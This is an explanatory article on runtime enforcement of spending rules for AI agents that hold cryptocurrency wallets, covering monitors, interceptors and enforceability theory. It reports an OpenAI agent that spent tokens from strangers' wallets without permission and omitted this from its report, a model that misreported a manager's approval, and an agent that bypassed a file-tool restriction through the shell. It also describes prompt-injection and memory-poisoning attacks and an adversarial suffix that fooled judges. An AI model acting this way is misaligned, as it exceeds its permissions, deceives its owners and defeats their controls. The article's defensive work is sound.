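# Runtime enforcement of spending rules for AI agents that transact on blockchains

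## How an AI agent spends money on a blockchain, and where rules can be applied

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. If that software has access to a cryptocurrency wallet, the model can choose to pay someone. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists toolkits that make this easy, including AgentKit and ElizaOS. AgentKit, from the exchange Coinbase, lets an agent manage a wallet and put programs on a blockchain. ElizaOS is a framework for building agents that trade tokens and run social media accounts.

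A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend by agreement, without a bank. An agent can open an account there without showing identification, which is a large part of the appeal. But without a bank, nobody can reverse a payment, so the owner (the person or organisation whose money the agent handles) needs limits that apply before the money moves. These limits form a spending policy, which is a set of rules on the amounts, recipients, assets, contracts and times of the agent's payments. Runtime enforcement means checking the agent's actions while it runs, and blocking, changing or delaying those that break a rule.

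### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an agent a wallet and tells it to pay the invoices that come in by email, but never to spend more than 100 dollars a day. A translator's invoice for 40 dollars arrives.

The software around the model combines the owner's instruction, a description of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions, and the email into a single sequence of text, which it gives to the model. The model responds with text that includes a tool call, a structured request for the software to act. Here the call might be `send_payment`, with the translator's address, the amount 40 and the asset USDC as arguments. No money has moved yet, so the software can still stop the payment at no cost by discarding the request.

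USDC is a stablecoin, a token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the US dollar. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that stablecoins make up the overwhelming share of payments under x402, a protocol websites use to charge software for access, and under similar schemes. The price of ether, the Ethereum blockchain's native currency, varies too much for invoices to be denominated in it.

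Next, the payment tool builds a transaction, the message that the network will process. USDC balances are recorded in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and that runs whenever a transaction calls it. To pay the translator, the tool has to call that contract. The transaction's recipient field therefore contains the address of the USDC contract, and its value field contains zero ether. The data field contains the translator's address and the amount, which is written as 40,000,000 because USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar. A check of only the recipient and value fields would allow this transaction as a payment of zero ether to a well-known contract. The transaction also sets a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and the sender pays for each unit in ether, so an agent that deals only in dollars usually still needs a little ether.

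The transaction is then signed with a private key, which is a long secret number. The signature proves that someone holding the key approved this exact transaction. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not which person or program produced it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset because possession alone gives control, as with cash, whereas the access key to a web service usually has a narrow scope. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this form of control is a poor fit for autonomous agents, which need delegated authority that the owner can cap and revoke.

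The signed transaction goes to the network and waits in a pool of pending transactions that anybody can read. This hardly matters for a plain transfer of 40 dollars, but when the agent is exchanging one token for another, a trading bot can buy first, push the price up, let the agent buy at the worse price and sell straight afterwards. Even without such a bot, the ledger keeps changing while the transaction waits, so a check that was correct at signing may be out of date at execution. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls the difference between the ledger's state at signing and at execution "state drift".

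Eventually a block producer puts the transaction into a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger. Every computer that validates the block runs the USDC contract's code, which checks the agent's balance, subtracts 40 dollars from it and adds them to the translator's. If a check inside the code fails, the transaction reverts, which means the network cancels all its effects except the fee. Reverting makes on-chain rules enforceable, because a contract can run a payment, compare the outcome with a rule and cancel the payment if it breaks the rule.

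A payment settles once the network reaches final agreement on the block that contains it. As Marino and Juels point out, banks can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, but a blockchain has no equivalent. Stablecoins are a partial exception because issuers such as Circle and Tether can freeze tokens. According to Allen and colleagues, they do so to enforce sanctions. That is little help to a firm whose agent has just paid the wrong invoice.

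### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The model received the rule "never spend more than 100 dollars a day" as text, and no later step in the payment uses it. The network handles a valid transfer of 4,000 dollars the same way as one of 40 dollars. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. She accepts putting the rule in the prompt, where it may guide the model toward sensible plans, but objects to counting it as enforcement when software could apply the same rule deterministically.

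Models given spending rules in a prompt sometimes break them because they get the arithmetic wrong. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of spring 2026 trade shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for about 30 days. The prompt set hard rules, including a cap of five times on leverage and a cap on the share of the portfolio in a single asset, and a program checked each decision against them. Pass rates on the hard rules ranged from 0.61 for Qwen3-Max to 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 0.68. The models often broke the single-asset cap because they added up existing holdings, new orders and price movements incorrectly. Newer models presumably do these sums better, but a model that keeps to its limit in 99% of payments still breaks it about twice in 200 payments.

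A model can also calculate correctly from the wrong facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper but break a policy, because the model can't see the facts needed to judge them. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes an expensive case involving their own agent, Lobstar Wilde, which gave small sums to strangers on social media. In February 2026 a software error made the agent's session unusable, so the owner started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading their old conversations. The agent reconstructed its habits from these, but not the fact that its wallet already held millions of tokens, a gift from the token's creator. It bought about 300 dollars' worth for a stranger, checked the balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million tokens for its purchase and sent them. They were worth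 roughly 450,000 dollars. Nobody had attacked the agent. A cap of 1,000 dollars per transfer, in software able to price the token, would have stopped the payment.

Models also invent grounds for an exception. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) documents small models that correctly released one item and then released a restricted item resembling it. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B ended by reporting that a manager had approved two refunds, of $2,150 and $2,400, when only one had been approved.

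Larger models can reason that a rule doesn't apply to their case. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to get a trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The model needed test tokens for fees but had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. After failing to get free tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock an account) were public, and found one with enough tokens. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission, then concluded that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later.

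All of these failures happened without an adversary, but an adversary can also exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions. In prompt injection, the adversary places instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the model follows them. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent sent the ether, first on the test network and then, with real money, on the main network.

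The researchers next wrapped all outside text in tags and instructed the model to treat anything inside them as data. This stopped that attack but not a slower one, in which the attacker planted text in the agent's memory by chatting with it on Discord. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent retrieved the planted text and sent the ether to the attacker's address. The models are now old, and Patlan and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut the success rate substantially. But the owner's rule and the attacker's text still arrive in the same input sequence, and nothing outside the model determines which one the agent follows.

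### Treating the model as untrusted

Runtime enforcement trusts the enforcement code but not the model, which it assumes may propose any transaction. This is simpler than fixing each of these failures separately, because misreading, invention, injection and deliberate theft can all be handled the same way. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for authorising agents' tool calls that is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

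Ghosh states the assumption explicitly for wallets. The attacker can put any content into anything the agent reads, see pending transactions, and act on the chain after a transaction is checked but before it is included in a block. Ghosh trusts the checking code and its custody of the key, the wallet's contract, the price data, and the policy itself, and assumes that token contracts report balances correctly.

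Enforcement code applies only the rules it has, and *Agenra* acknowledges that it cannot enforce a rule somebody forgot to write. If a directory of approved payees returns a wrong address, the monitor will follow its lookup rule correctly and still allow a payment to the wrong place. Even a perfect monitor cannot prevent in-policy loss, which is money lost through transactions that each satisfy the spending policy. If the model may propose any transaction, a limit of 100 dollars a day permits a loss of 36,500 dollars a year, and the owner should choose the limit with that in mind.

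### Where on the path a rule can act

The translator's payment offers four places to apply a rule.

| Point on the path | Mechanism | What a rule can examine | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Response interceptor, which checks the output before any tool runs | The tool call, with a readable amount and payee, and the conversation around it | A payment made without that tool, for example by a script |
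| Signing | Signing service, which holds the key apart from the agent | The exact transaction | Changes on the chain after signing; payments signed with another key |
| Execution | Smart-contract wallet or on-chain transaction proxy, whose code rejects forbidden calls | The transaction's effects as they happen | Anything the chain has no record of, such as whether the owner owes the money |
| After execution | Monitoring with a circuit breaker | The pattern across many payments | Whatever the agent spent before the halt |

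At later points on this path, a payment is harder to interpret, but it is more certain to be the one that executes. An interceptor can compare the 40 dollars with the invoice, which a contract normally cannot do, but a contract applies its rule to the transaction that actually executes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends putting hard constraints, such as spending caps and approved counterparties, as close to the wallet as possible so that they hold even when the software running the agent misbehaves.

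In 1972 James Anderson described a standard for such a checkpoint, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Every action must pass through the monitor, the program under control must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it is correct. A rule in a prompt meets none of these three requirements, which *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies to agents.

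Many controls that developers build outside the prompt also fall short. *Ring-0 by Default* examined three command-line agents in which the file tool refused to write to a protected path, but the agent could make the same write through the shell. Similarly, an agent can bypass an interceptor that guards `send_payment` if it can read the file containing the private key. In OpenAI's Sepolia case, the model paid from a stranger's wallet, so no limit on the owner's wallet would have applied to that payment. A second language model used as a monitor is also vulnerable because its input includes the text of the action it is judging, and an attacker who can shape that text can use it to attack the monitor too.

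Systems designed with Anderson's requirements in mind meet them to varying degrees. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a monitor that checks every tool call without using a model to make the decision. The paper reports that the monitor is only partially tamper-proof and that an adversary can evade its text matching. Ghosh's checking program is about 300 lines of Python, which one person could read in an afternoon, but it relies on an automated theorem solver and a simulated copy of the blockchain, both far larger.

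### Advance limits and circuit breakers

Allen and colleagues divide the guardrails for agents on blockchains by when they act. Spending caps and limits on the rate of transactions constrain the agent in advance, and contracts can apply them directly. Other guardrails detect abnormal behaviour and interrupt it before the damage grows. Their example is a circuit breaker that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending speeds up abnormally or its conduct departs from what its operator declared, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Allen and colleagues see a need for both kinds because a bad reputation forms only after the harm, and a blockchain has no operator who can suspend the agent or reverse its transfers.

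*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a runtime circuit breaker as an automated halt, for one agent or a whole market, that limits the consequences of a failure once thresholds are crossed. In AI safety, "circuit breaker" also refers to a training method that Andy Zou and colleagues named in 2024. It changes a model's weights to divert the internal representations that lead to harmful output, so the model produces a refusal or gibberish instead. This method works inside the model, which is untrusted under the threat model here, and it does not track spending.

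The translator's firm shows why an owner might want both an advance limit and a breaker that halts the agent. Say its agent normally makes two payments a day, and one morning it makes thirty payments of 3 dollars within ten minutes. The total is only 90 dollars, so the daily limit doesn't stop them. A breaker set to trip at the tenth payment in an hour stops the agent after 30 dollars. But a breaker that watches completed payments can't prevent a single wrong payment of 4,000 dollars, so only the advance limit helps there. Allen and colleagues leave open which safety properties a blockchain can enforce against an agent that controls its own assets, and what on-chain mechanisms that would require.

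## Which spending rules a runtime monitor can enforce

Between about 2000 and 2012, computer scientists worked out most of the theory of what a monitor can enforce on an ordinary program, and it applies to payments with few changes. Two spending rules can sound alike even though a monitor can enforce only one of them. For example, a monitor can guarantee that an agent never spends more than 100 dollars a day, but no monitor can guarantee that the agent eventually pays every valid invoice.

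### Safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that check each step of a program just before the program takes it and can respond only by halting the program. Such a monitor can use earlier steps, but not what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that can be broken only at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can make the execution acceptable.

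The daily limit is a safety property. If the agent has spent 75 dollars today and pays another 30, that payment breaks the rule, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. Even a refund can't, because only outgoing payments count toward the limit. So the monitor can block the payment that would break the rule, and it never interferes with an agent that stays under the limit.

Other rules fail Schneider's test because they depend on what would have happened under different circumstances. For example, an owner might want text from strangers never to cause a payment. Whether a stranger's email caused a payment depends on what the agent would have done without it, and the record of a single run doesn't contain that information. Schneider's own example is information flow, or whether one value influences another. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all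 payments once the agent has read outside text. That rule would prevent an agent whose job is to pay invoices received by email from paying any of them.

### A daily cap as an automaton

Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata. An automaton has a state and a list of permitted steps, each with a condition and an update to the state. If no condition on the list holds, the program may not take the step. The translator's firm could write its daily cap like this:

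```
state:  day = today,  spent = 0

pay(amount, date)  if date = day and spent + amount ≤ 100
                   then spent := spent + amount

pay(amount, date)  if date > day and amount ≤ 100
                   then day := date, spent := amount
```

Suppose the agent proposes payments of 40, 35, 30 and 25 dollars on one day. The first two bring `spent` to 75. The payment of 30 would bring it to 105, which neither condition allows, so the monitor refuses it and `spent` stays at 75. The payment of 25 then goes through and brings the total to exactly 100. Schneider's original monitor would have halted the agent at the third payment. He notes that giving a monitor the option of letting the program continue with a different step does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, so in principle a monitor can refuse a single payment instead of halting the agent and still enforce the same rules.

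The automaton needs to store only a date and a number, not a list of past payments. USDC amounts are counted in millionths of a dollar, so `spent` is a whole number between 0 and 100 million, which fits in four bytes. An owner can run several automata side by side, such as one for the cap and one for approved recipients, and block a payment if any of them rejects it.

Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor apply here too. The agent must not be able to change `spent` or set the clock, and `pay` must cover every way of moving money. The second requirement is easy to miss with token contracts, because an agent can also authorise another account to withdraw tokens later, and an automaton that counts only transfers would not count that authorisation as spending.

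### Why a monitor cannot guarantee that invoices get paid

An unpaid invoice never proves that the agent has broken the rule "eventually pay every valid invoice", because the agent might still pay tomorrow. This rule is a liveness property, meaning that a program can still satisfy it whatever the program has done so far. Halting the agent only prevents it from paying. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

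Adding a deadline doesn't make the rule enforceable. If the agent must pay each invoice within 30 days, a violation occurs at a definite moment, the end of the thirtieth day, so the rule is a safety property. But a monitor can't stop the deadline from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. Its example of an unenforceable rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The paper contrasts this with a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing the login. By the same reasoning, an owner can enforce a ban on payments for an hour after a failed check.

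A monitor also cannot control prices, so it cannot enforce a rule that ether must never exceed 40% of a trading agent's portfolio. It can refuse a purchase that would take the share above 40%, but a rise in ether's price can still push the share past that limit. An enforceable rule would forbid only the purchases.

Besides halting a program, the monitors described in *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) can suppress a single action or insert actions of their own. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any program that already obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked every action would count as a success.

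Ligatti and colleagues' main example is a market where a customer takes apples and pays for them, in either order, and the rule requires both or neither. If the customer takes apples first, the edit automaton holds that action back, and when the payment arrives it releases the two together. A halting monitor can't do this, since it must either let the customer take the apples before paying or stop a customer who was about to pay. They prove that a monitor can enforce any rule on single runs by holding actions back until they form a complete, acceptable sequence, provided every run ends and software can decide whether a finished run complies.

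An agent that pays invoices may run indefinitely, however. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extend the analysis to such programs. A monitor can enforce a rule by holding back actions if a compliant run keeps returning to a point where the run so far satisfies the rule. A firm that receives one invoice at a time, and pays it before the next arrives, returns to such a point after each payment. If the invoices overlap, the firm may pay every one and still always have one outstanding, so a monitor that waited until no invoice was outstanding would wait forever. The paper proves this for programs that open and close resources, and invoices have the same structure.

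Holding a payment back also means pretending to the agent that it has gone through. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and decide later whether to send it, because the program may need the reply. Payments have the same problem, as a translator won't confirm receiving money that hasn't arrived. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turns this into a proof about agents. Take the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce it by delaying the payment. A gate that must decide before an irreversible payment can't, because it has to allow the payment in case the confirmation comes, and then the confirmation may never come. (A blockchain offers a partial way round when both steps fit into one transaction, which can revert unless both happen.)

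The remaining option is for the monitor to insert the missing payment by paying overdue invoices itself. It would need the private key and some way to tell which invoices are valid. The owner would then have a second program that can spend money, and that program would need its own limits.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The daily cap already depends on what the agent did earlier in the day. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, give a general form for rules like it. Each policy is a function

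π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A identifies the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step violates the policy, and for most policies it is simply 0 or 1. Access control usually covers only the case that uses the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid email, but it can't forbid email after the agent has read a confidential database. A prompt, which evaluates nothing, doesn't fit the form at all.

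For the translator's firm, some rules might divide as follows.

| Rule | What the check needs | When software can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the version of its code that the owner registered | The agent's identity | Before the task |
| The agent has no tool for trading tokens | The agent's identity and its list of tools | Before the task |
| Pay only addresses on the approved list | The proposed payment | At each payment |
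| Spend at most 100 dollars a day | The proposed payment and the day's total | At each payment |
| Pay more than 50 dollars only with approval | The proposed payment and the record of approvals | At each payment |
| All the firm's agents together spend at most 200 dollars a day | The proposed payment and a shared total | At each payment |

Checking some rules before the task starts saves work at every later step. Software can usually check the others without rereading all of the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values, such as whether an approval has occurred and how many steps the agent has taken. Software can track a day's total spending the same way.

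Two of the example rules would need tightening before an owner used them for payments. The first checks permitted operating hours before the task begins, but an agent that starts at 16:50 may still be paying at 19:00, so payment software has to check the clock before each payment. The second lets a high-risk agent take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in the path, so approval of the translator's 40 dollars would also allow a later payment of 4,000. The record has to tie each approval to one payee and one amount, and the approval has to expire after the payment.

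Kaptein and colleagues require a policy function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who supplies the same inputs gets the same decision. This requirement suits rules about spending totals and address lists, but it is harder to write a deterministic function that decides whether an invoice is genuine.

### Exact rules and rules that need a judge

Ray identifies four ways agents can depart from the assumptions of the classical theory. A monitor may have to rely on fallible judgement to decide whether a condition holds. An action's effects may be irreversible. Actions carry unbounded data, since they can specify any amount and any of an unlimited number of addresses. Untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes. Ray proves separate theorems for different combinations of these, but none covers all four.

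The first theorem assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to every query in its rules. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties for which its memory is enough to recognise a compliant history. Ray's example is a payments assistant with a daily cap for each recipient. The gate keeps a counter, *spent*, for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* if *spent + v ≤ c*, where *c* is the cap. Each check reads only one counter, even though the number of recipients can grow without limit.

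An owner may want to check whether a rule set can ever block anything, since a mistake could make it useless. Ray shows that no program can always answer this question if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The question is always answerable, though perhaps slowly, for a restricted language in which counters only go up and each condition compares one counter with a fixed number. Daily caps and quotas fit this language. A rule such as "never spend more on advertising than on translation" doesn't, because it compares two counters. A monitor could still apply that rule to each payment, but Ray's guarantee that the rule set can be checked automatically would no longer hold.

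The remaining theorems deal with judges that make mistakes, such as a language model that decides whether a payment looks fraudulent. A judge can miss a bad payment or block a good one, and a stricter threshold reduces misses but blocks more good payments. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off that no combination of judges using only that information can beat. If a judge misses a fraction β of bad payments, independently each time, at least one of *H* bad payments gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a 1% miss rate, for example, the probability that at least one of 100 bad payments gets through is about 63%.

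Ray's paper uses "certified" in two senses. For exact rules, it means that the gate enforces the policy on every possible sequence of proposals. For judged rules, it means that the average risk stays under a chosen level, provided that the bad payments used to set the threshold resemble those the agent will later propose. Neither means that the agent is safe in general, and a gate can earn the second kind of certificate by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's gate blocked everything because the sample was too small. The method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) from *n* known violations, and each half of the data held only 17 or 18. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. A current model would presumably do better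 than this small one from 2024, but an owner who wants at most a 5% risk over 20 payments, calibrating payment by payment, would still need 399 examples of bad payments.

An attacker can break the resemblance that the certificate depends on. Ray appended a 16-token suffix to the text that the judges read, claiming prior approval from an administrator. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate on each payment by up to η, Ray's bound on the risk over *H* payments grows by *H*η. Over 20 payments, a rise of 5 points adds 100 points to the bound, which makes the bound worthless.

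Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so an owner can't predict a judge's performance from logs of an agent running without one. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes with and without a judge. A strict judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a matched rerun of 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when that judge was present. If an agent rewords a refused request, a fallible judge may approve the new version, but a spending cap will block an excessive payment however many times the agent tries.

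Software can therefore check rules about amounts, recipients, assets, contracts and times exactly, using the transaction and a few stored values. A dollar limit on a token with a fluctuating price also needs a source for that price. Software can't check a rule like "Make only sensible purchases" this way. A person or a model has to judge whether the firm needed the translation and whether 40 dollars was a fair price, and will sometimes be wrong. If that person or model approves a forged invoice, the daily cap still limits that day's loss to 100 dollars.

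## Response interceptors: checking the model's output before it becomes an action

A response interceptor checks each tool call before any software carries it out. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes this check as a function

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L. Like Kaptein and colleagues' policy functions, it must be deterministic, and it must deny the call if the rules are unavailable or the agent's record has expired.

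### One swap request, step by step

Suppose the translator's firm has plenty of USDC, but its agent is running out of ether for fees. The owner lets the agent swap small amounts on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. The agent may sell only USDC and buy only ether, for at most 25 dollars per swap, and the ether must go to the firm's own wallet. Slippage, the amount by which the final price may be worse than the quoted one, must not exceed 1%. The model returns this tool call:

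```
{"name": "swap_tokens",
 "arguments": {
   "chain": "base",
   "sell": {"token": "USDC", "amount": "20"},
   "buy":  {"token": "ETH"},
   "options": {"max_slippage": 5,
               "recipient": "0x7a3f...91c2"}}}
```

The interceptor must capture the model's output before the rest of the agent's software acts on it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) does this by replacing functions in the library the agent uses to call its model. The agent's own code stays the same, and the agent waits until a separate checking service returns a decision.

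Next, the interceptor parses the text and compares it with the tool's definition. It should reject calls that name unknown tools, omit required fields or contain values of the wrong type, instead of guessing what the model meant. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on customer-service tasks, and 551 of the 1,702 calls that its monitor stopped were invalid in this way, mostly because the agent called tools that belonged to the customer. Ambiguous output is also a security problem. If a call contains two `amount` fields, some parsers keep the first and others the last, so the interceptor might check 20 dollars while the tool sends 2,000. To prevent this, the interceptor can send the tool the version it has parsed instead of the original text.

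The recipient is inside `options`, where a check of the top-level fields would miss it. AEGIS extracts every string from the arguments down to 32 levels of nesting, up to a maximum of 10,000 strings. If it cuts anything off, it flags the call as suspicious.

The interceptor then converts names and units into a standard form. Anybody can issue a token named "USDC", so the interceptor looks up the name in a table that the owner controls. Base's documentation gives the USDC contract's address, which begins 0x8335, and the chain's number, 8453. Addresses can contain upper-case or lower-case letters, so the interceptor converts them to one form before comparing them. The amount becomes 20,000,000, in millionths of a dollar. Software counts ether in units of 10^-18, so applying ether's scale to USDC would multiply the amount by a trillion. The slippage of 5 is ambiguous. If the tool treats it as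 a percentage, it equals 500 basis points (hundredths of a percent), but a rule that treats it as 5 basis points would let it through.

With everything in standard form, the rules are simple to evaluate.

| Rule | Value in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sell USDC and buy ether, on chain 8453 | USDC for ether on 8453 | Pass |
| At most 25 dollars per swap | 20 dollars | Pass |
| Ether goes to the firm's wallet | The firm's address | Pass |
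| Slippage of at most 100 basis points | 500 basis points | Fail |

If ether costs 2,500 dollars, 20 dollars should buy 0.008 ether before fees. With a 5% slippage limit, the agent would accept as little as 0.0076 ether, and a trading bot could take the difference. Lowering the limit to 1% would raise the minimum to 0.00792 ether. The 5% limit puts only 1 dollar at risk here, but it would put 1,000 dollars at risk on a swap of 20,000 dollars.

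Sometimes the data a rule needs is missing. For example, if a list of blocked addresses fails to load and the software treats it as empty, a rule that the recipient must not be on the list would pass every address. Sankar and colleagues' monitor therefore distinguishes a condition that is false from one it could not evaluate, and refuses the call in the second case.

Besides allowing or blocking the swap, the interceptor could rewrite it by lowering the slippage to 1%. That is fairly safe, because it only makes the terms stricter. Rewriting an amount is riskier. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and software reduces a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Paying an invoice usually doesn't allow this, since a part payment leaves the firm in debt to the translator. Sankar and colleagues tested their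 software on 252 calls that the monitor had refused because of an argument's value. It found a permitted version of 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The search ran after the agents had finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have done better with the corrected calls.

The interceptor can also refer the decision to a person. *AESP* (2026), a design for agent payments, sends a request to human review whenever no policy permits it. AEGIS pauses the agent and checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided. The price of ether may have moved by then, so after a swap is approved, the software should fetch a new quote and run the rules again.

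Finally, the interceptor logs the decision. AEGIS signs each record and includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the previous record. If somebody later edits an old record, the fingerprints no longer match. Sankar and colleagues' monitor also writes an entry before the tool runs, so a crash halfway through a payment still leaves a record.

### What the model receives after a refusal

The model needs to know that the swap did not happen, or it may go on to make payments that depend on the new ether. A useful reply might look like this:

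```
{"executed": false,
 "failed_rule": "max_slippage",
 "requested_bps": 500,
 "limit_bps": 100,
 "hint": "Request the swap again with max_slippage 1 or lower",
 "attempts_left": 2}
```

*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct its request without help. Sending each refusal to the user instead would shift the work of enforcement onto them.

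Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of explaining a refusal by running five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, through retail, airline and telecom tasks. In one group of runs, the agent was told only that a call had not been executed, while in the other it also received the violated rule and a hint. The explanation cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, most refused actions never went through, including many that should not have.

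Explaining the limit also shows a manipulated agent exactly how much it can spend. An owner can accept this if they have set the limit at an amount they can afford to lose, because the limit works whether or not the agent knows it.

An agent that keeps repeating a refused request moves no money, but each attempt requires another call to the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and manually confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Uncapped retries caused 17 of them. The planner in LiteRAG, for example, asked its model for a new plan whenever the software could not read the last one or rejected it, with no limit on the number of attempts. When a sample assistant from NVIDIA received empty output, it added a request for "a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, so the input grew with each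 attempt.

Fewer than 1% of the projects contained a confirmed loop. The common agent frameworks offer turn limits, but Hou and colleagues point out that a limit on an inner agent does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting it. The interceptor should therefore count refusals per task and keep the count when the agent restarts.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a cap on total steps, such as 50, and a test for repeated actions. The software computes a hash of each tool call with its arguments and reports a loop if

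hash(action_i) = hash(action_j), with i < j and j − i ≤ W

where W is the number of recent steps it looks back over. This catches an agent that sends the same swap again. It misses one that asks for slippage of 5%, then 4.9%, then 4.8%, because each request has a different hash. Counting refusals by tool and failed rule catches both. After the third refusal for slippage, say, the interceptor could end the task and notify the owner.

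Timeouts need different handling, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through. In simulated software-engineering tasks, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether agents would reuse an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled an extra key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

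Payment software can make this choice instead of the model. Every Ethereum transaction carries a sequence number for its account, and the network executes only one transaction per number. Resending the same signed transaction therefore cannot pay the translator twice, but a new tool call creates a new transaction, which can. Sankar and colleagues' monitor never automatically retries a call whose outcome is unknown, and it keeps counting that call against any quota.

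### Writing the rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduce a small language for rules like the ones in the swap example. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, one or more predicates, which are conditions to check, and an enforcement action. Their own payment example asks the user to confirm any transfer to somebody who is not a verified family member. The firm's rule that payments above 50 dollars need approval could look like this:

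```
rule @approve_large_payment
trigger send_payment
check
    amount_above_50
    !has_matching_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to call `send_payment`, the software evaluates both predicates, and if both are true it pauses and asks the user. The language can only negate conditions and combine them with "and". The predicates are ordinary Python functions that do all the arithmetic, so a mistake in `amount_above_50` breaks the rule even if the rule itself looks clear.

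AgentSpec has four general enforcement actions. `stop` ends the task, `user_inspection` sends the action to a person for review, and `invoke_action` runs an action the developer chose in advance. `llm_self_examine` prompts the model with the rule it violated so that it can propose a different action. With an untrusted model, `llm_self_examine` protects money only if the new action is checked against the same rules.

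AgentSpec allows any action that matches none of its rules. Sankar and colleagues' monitor blocks a call unless a rule permits it and the call meets every other requirement. Blocking by default suits payments better. If a developer adds a `swap_tokens` tool and forgets to write rules for it, AgentSpec lets the agent use it freely, while the monitor blocks it until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

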